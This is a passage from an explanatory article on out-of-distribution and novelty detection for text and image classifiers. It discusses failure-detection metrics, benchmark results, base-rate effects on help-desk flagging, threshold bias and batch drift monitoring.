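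Zhang and Wischik are more hopeful in *Falsehoods that ML researchers believe about OOD detection*. They accept that a low p(x) is an unreliable sign of novelty, but argue that a likelihood ratio such as q(x)/p(x), which follows from Bayes' rule, is a principled solution. Nobody knows q(x), the distribution of the new documents, so the detector has to approximate it. A poor approximation could cause the same trouble as an "other" class made of cups and skyscrapers.

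### Detecting new classes or detecting mistakes

People often want a detector to help them avoid wrong labels, but unfamiliar documents are only one cause of wrong labels. In *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022) argue that in such cases a test should measure mistakes directly. A standard test rewards a detector for accepting a known document even when the classifier mislabels it. It can also penalise the detector for accepting an unusual document that the classifier labels correctly.

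They ranked images by a confidence score, calculated the error rate among the accepted images at every possible threshold, and averaged the results. Suppose a classifier labels four documents and its labels, from most to least confident, are right, right, wrong and right. The error rates for accepting one, two, three and four documents are 0, 0, 1/3 and 1/4, so the average is 0.146. A lower average is better. The measure depends on the classifier's accuracy as well as the ranking.

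The table shows this figure multiplied by 1,000, as Jaeger and colleagues report it. Both scores come from pre-trained vision transformers, a kind of image network.

| Change | Test | MSP | Mahalanobis distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distant new classes | House numbers known, everyday objects and animals new | 52.7 | 48.8 |
| Nearby new classes | Some digits held out of the house numbers | 147 | 124 |
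| Nearby new classes | Some animals held out of wildlife photographs | 267 | 360 |
| New varieties of known classes | A new kind of fish, for example, where "fish" is a label | 70.0 | 158 |
| Altered images of known classes | Blur, noise and similar damage | 69.0 | 83.4 |

Jaeger and colleagues conclude that detectors designed for OOD data led on distant new classes, lost this lead on nearby ones, and did much worse than scores based on softmax probabilities when the labels stayed the same. However, the results for nearby classes varied between datasets. In two tests that each held out 40% of the classes at random, the Mahalanobis distance beat MSP on digits but did far worse than MSP on animals.

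The row for new varieties resembles 20Newsgroups-6S, where a post about PC hardware could be new while the label "computers" still fitted, but in this row a correct label counts as a success. The Mahalanobis distance did poorly, probably because it gave low confidence to unfamiliar fish that the classifier had labelled correctly. For text, Arora, Huang and He found a related reversal in the ranking of MSP and perplexity when they moved from held-out classes to new sources.

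Recent image studies still find nearby novelty much harder to detect than distant novelty. In *Beyond the Class Subspace* (2026), a detector using a pre-trained model's features wrongly accepted 1% of images from other domains but 81% of images of new classes from the same domain. *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (2026) took its OOD images from ImageNet's own validation set. With 95% of known images accepted, even the best of 21 detectors accepted most of the OOD images on every ordinary classifier tested.

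### When new documents are rare

A detector with the same error rates can be useful in a test and nearly useless at a help desk, because the proportion of new documents is different. Suppose it catches 90% of new documents and wrongly flags 10% of known ones. The share of its flags that are right is

0.9π / [0.9π + 0.1(1 − π)],

where π is again the share of new documents. The table gives the result for four values of π.

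| New documents | Flags per 1,000 documents | Flags that are right | Accepted documents that are new |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 108 | 8% | 0.1% |
| 10% | 180 | 50% | 1.2% |
| 50% | 500 | 90% | 10% |
| 75% | 700 | 96% | 25% |

The last row matches a test on 20 Newsgroups with five groups known. The first row is probably closer to what a help desk sees in an ordinary week. There, staff would have to read 108 of every 1,000 messages to find nine new ones. For half the flags to be right, the detector could wrongly flag no more than about 0.9% of known messages while still catching 90% of the new ones.

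Drift lowers the share of flags that are correct. If 1% of documents were new and the false-alarm rate rose from 2.3% to 15.1%, as in the estimates in *Hitting a Moving Target*, that share would fall from 28% to 6%.

A threshold chosen with one kind of OOD data may not work for another either. *A Less Biased Evaluation of Out-of-distribution Sample Detectors* (Shafaei, Schmidt and Little, 2019), an image study, chose each detector's threshold with one set of OOD images and tested it on a different set. Accuracy was much lower than when the same set was used for both. The study used equal numbers of known and OOD images and left users to adjust for the actual proportion. A help desk would make the equivalent mistake if it chose the threshold with held-out returns messages and relied on it to catch questions about a data breach.

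A company can also look for changes in a whole batch of messages instead of judging each one. In a week with 10,000 known messages, the detector in the table would flag about 1,000, give or take 30 by chance. If 1% of the messages were new, it would flag about 1,080. Most of the flags would still be wrong, but the higher total would suggest that something had changed. A rise in returns could have the same effect, so someone would still have to read a sample to find the cause.

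Common drift detection methods use statistical tests to decide whether two batches of data come from the same distribution. *DetAIL* (2022) describes a tool for monitoring deployed text systems. It cites experiments showing that drift detectors designed for simple sensor data need adapting to text, because each document is represented as a long list of numbers.

### Where a held-out class is close to the real problem

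Some systems receive documents on new subjects in much the way that a held-out-class test assumes. A help desk receives questions about a newly launched product, or a news archive sorted by subject receives articles about a new disease. In both cases, the new documents come through the usual channel, many people write about the same thing, and staff eventually create a label for it. A held-out class has all these properties, while film reviews added to a set of newsgroup posts have almost none. Ahmed and Courville made a similar argument about image tests.

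The argument of Li, Lu and colleagues is also weaker here. They accept that an "other" class can work if its examples represent later inputs. A help desk may have years of messages that fitted no label, and new questions about the same business could well resemble them. Real posts about other subjects helped in this way in the PnPOOD experiments.

The main remaining differences are the proportion of new documents and the order in which they arrive. A company with dated records could reproduce both by replaying its own history. It would choose a label that staff added in the past, such as "data breach", and train a classifier on messages that predate the first one about the breach. It would then run the detector on the following months' messages in their original order, using a language model pre-trained before the breach.

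At the error rates in the table, only about 2% of flags would be correct when 0.2% of messages were about the breach, rising to about a third once 5% were. The company could count how many customers had written about the breach before staff noticed the pattern, and how many of their messages had gone to the billing desk by then.
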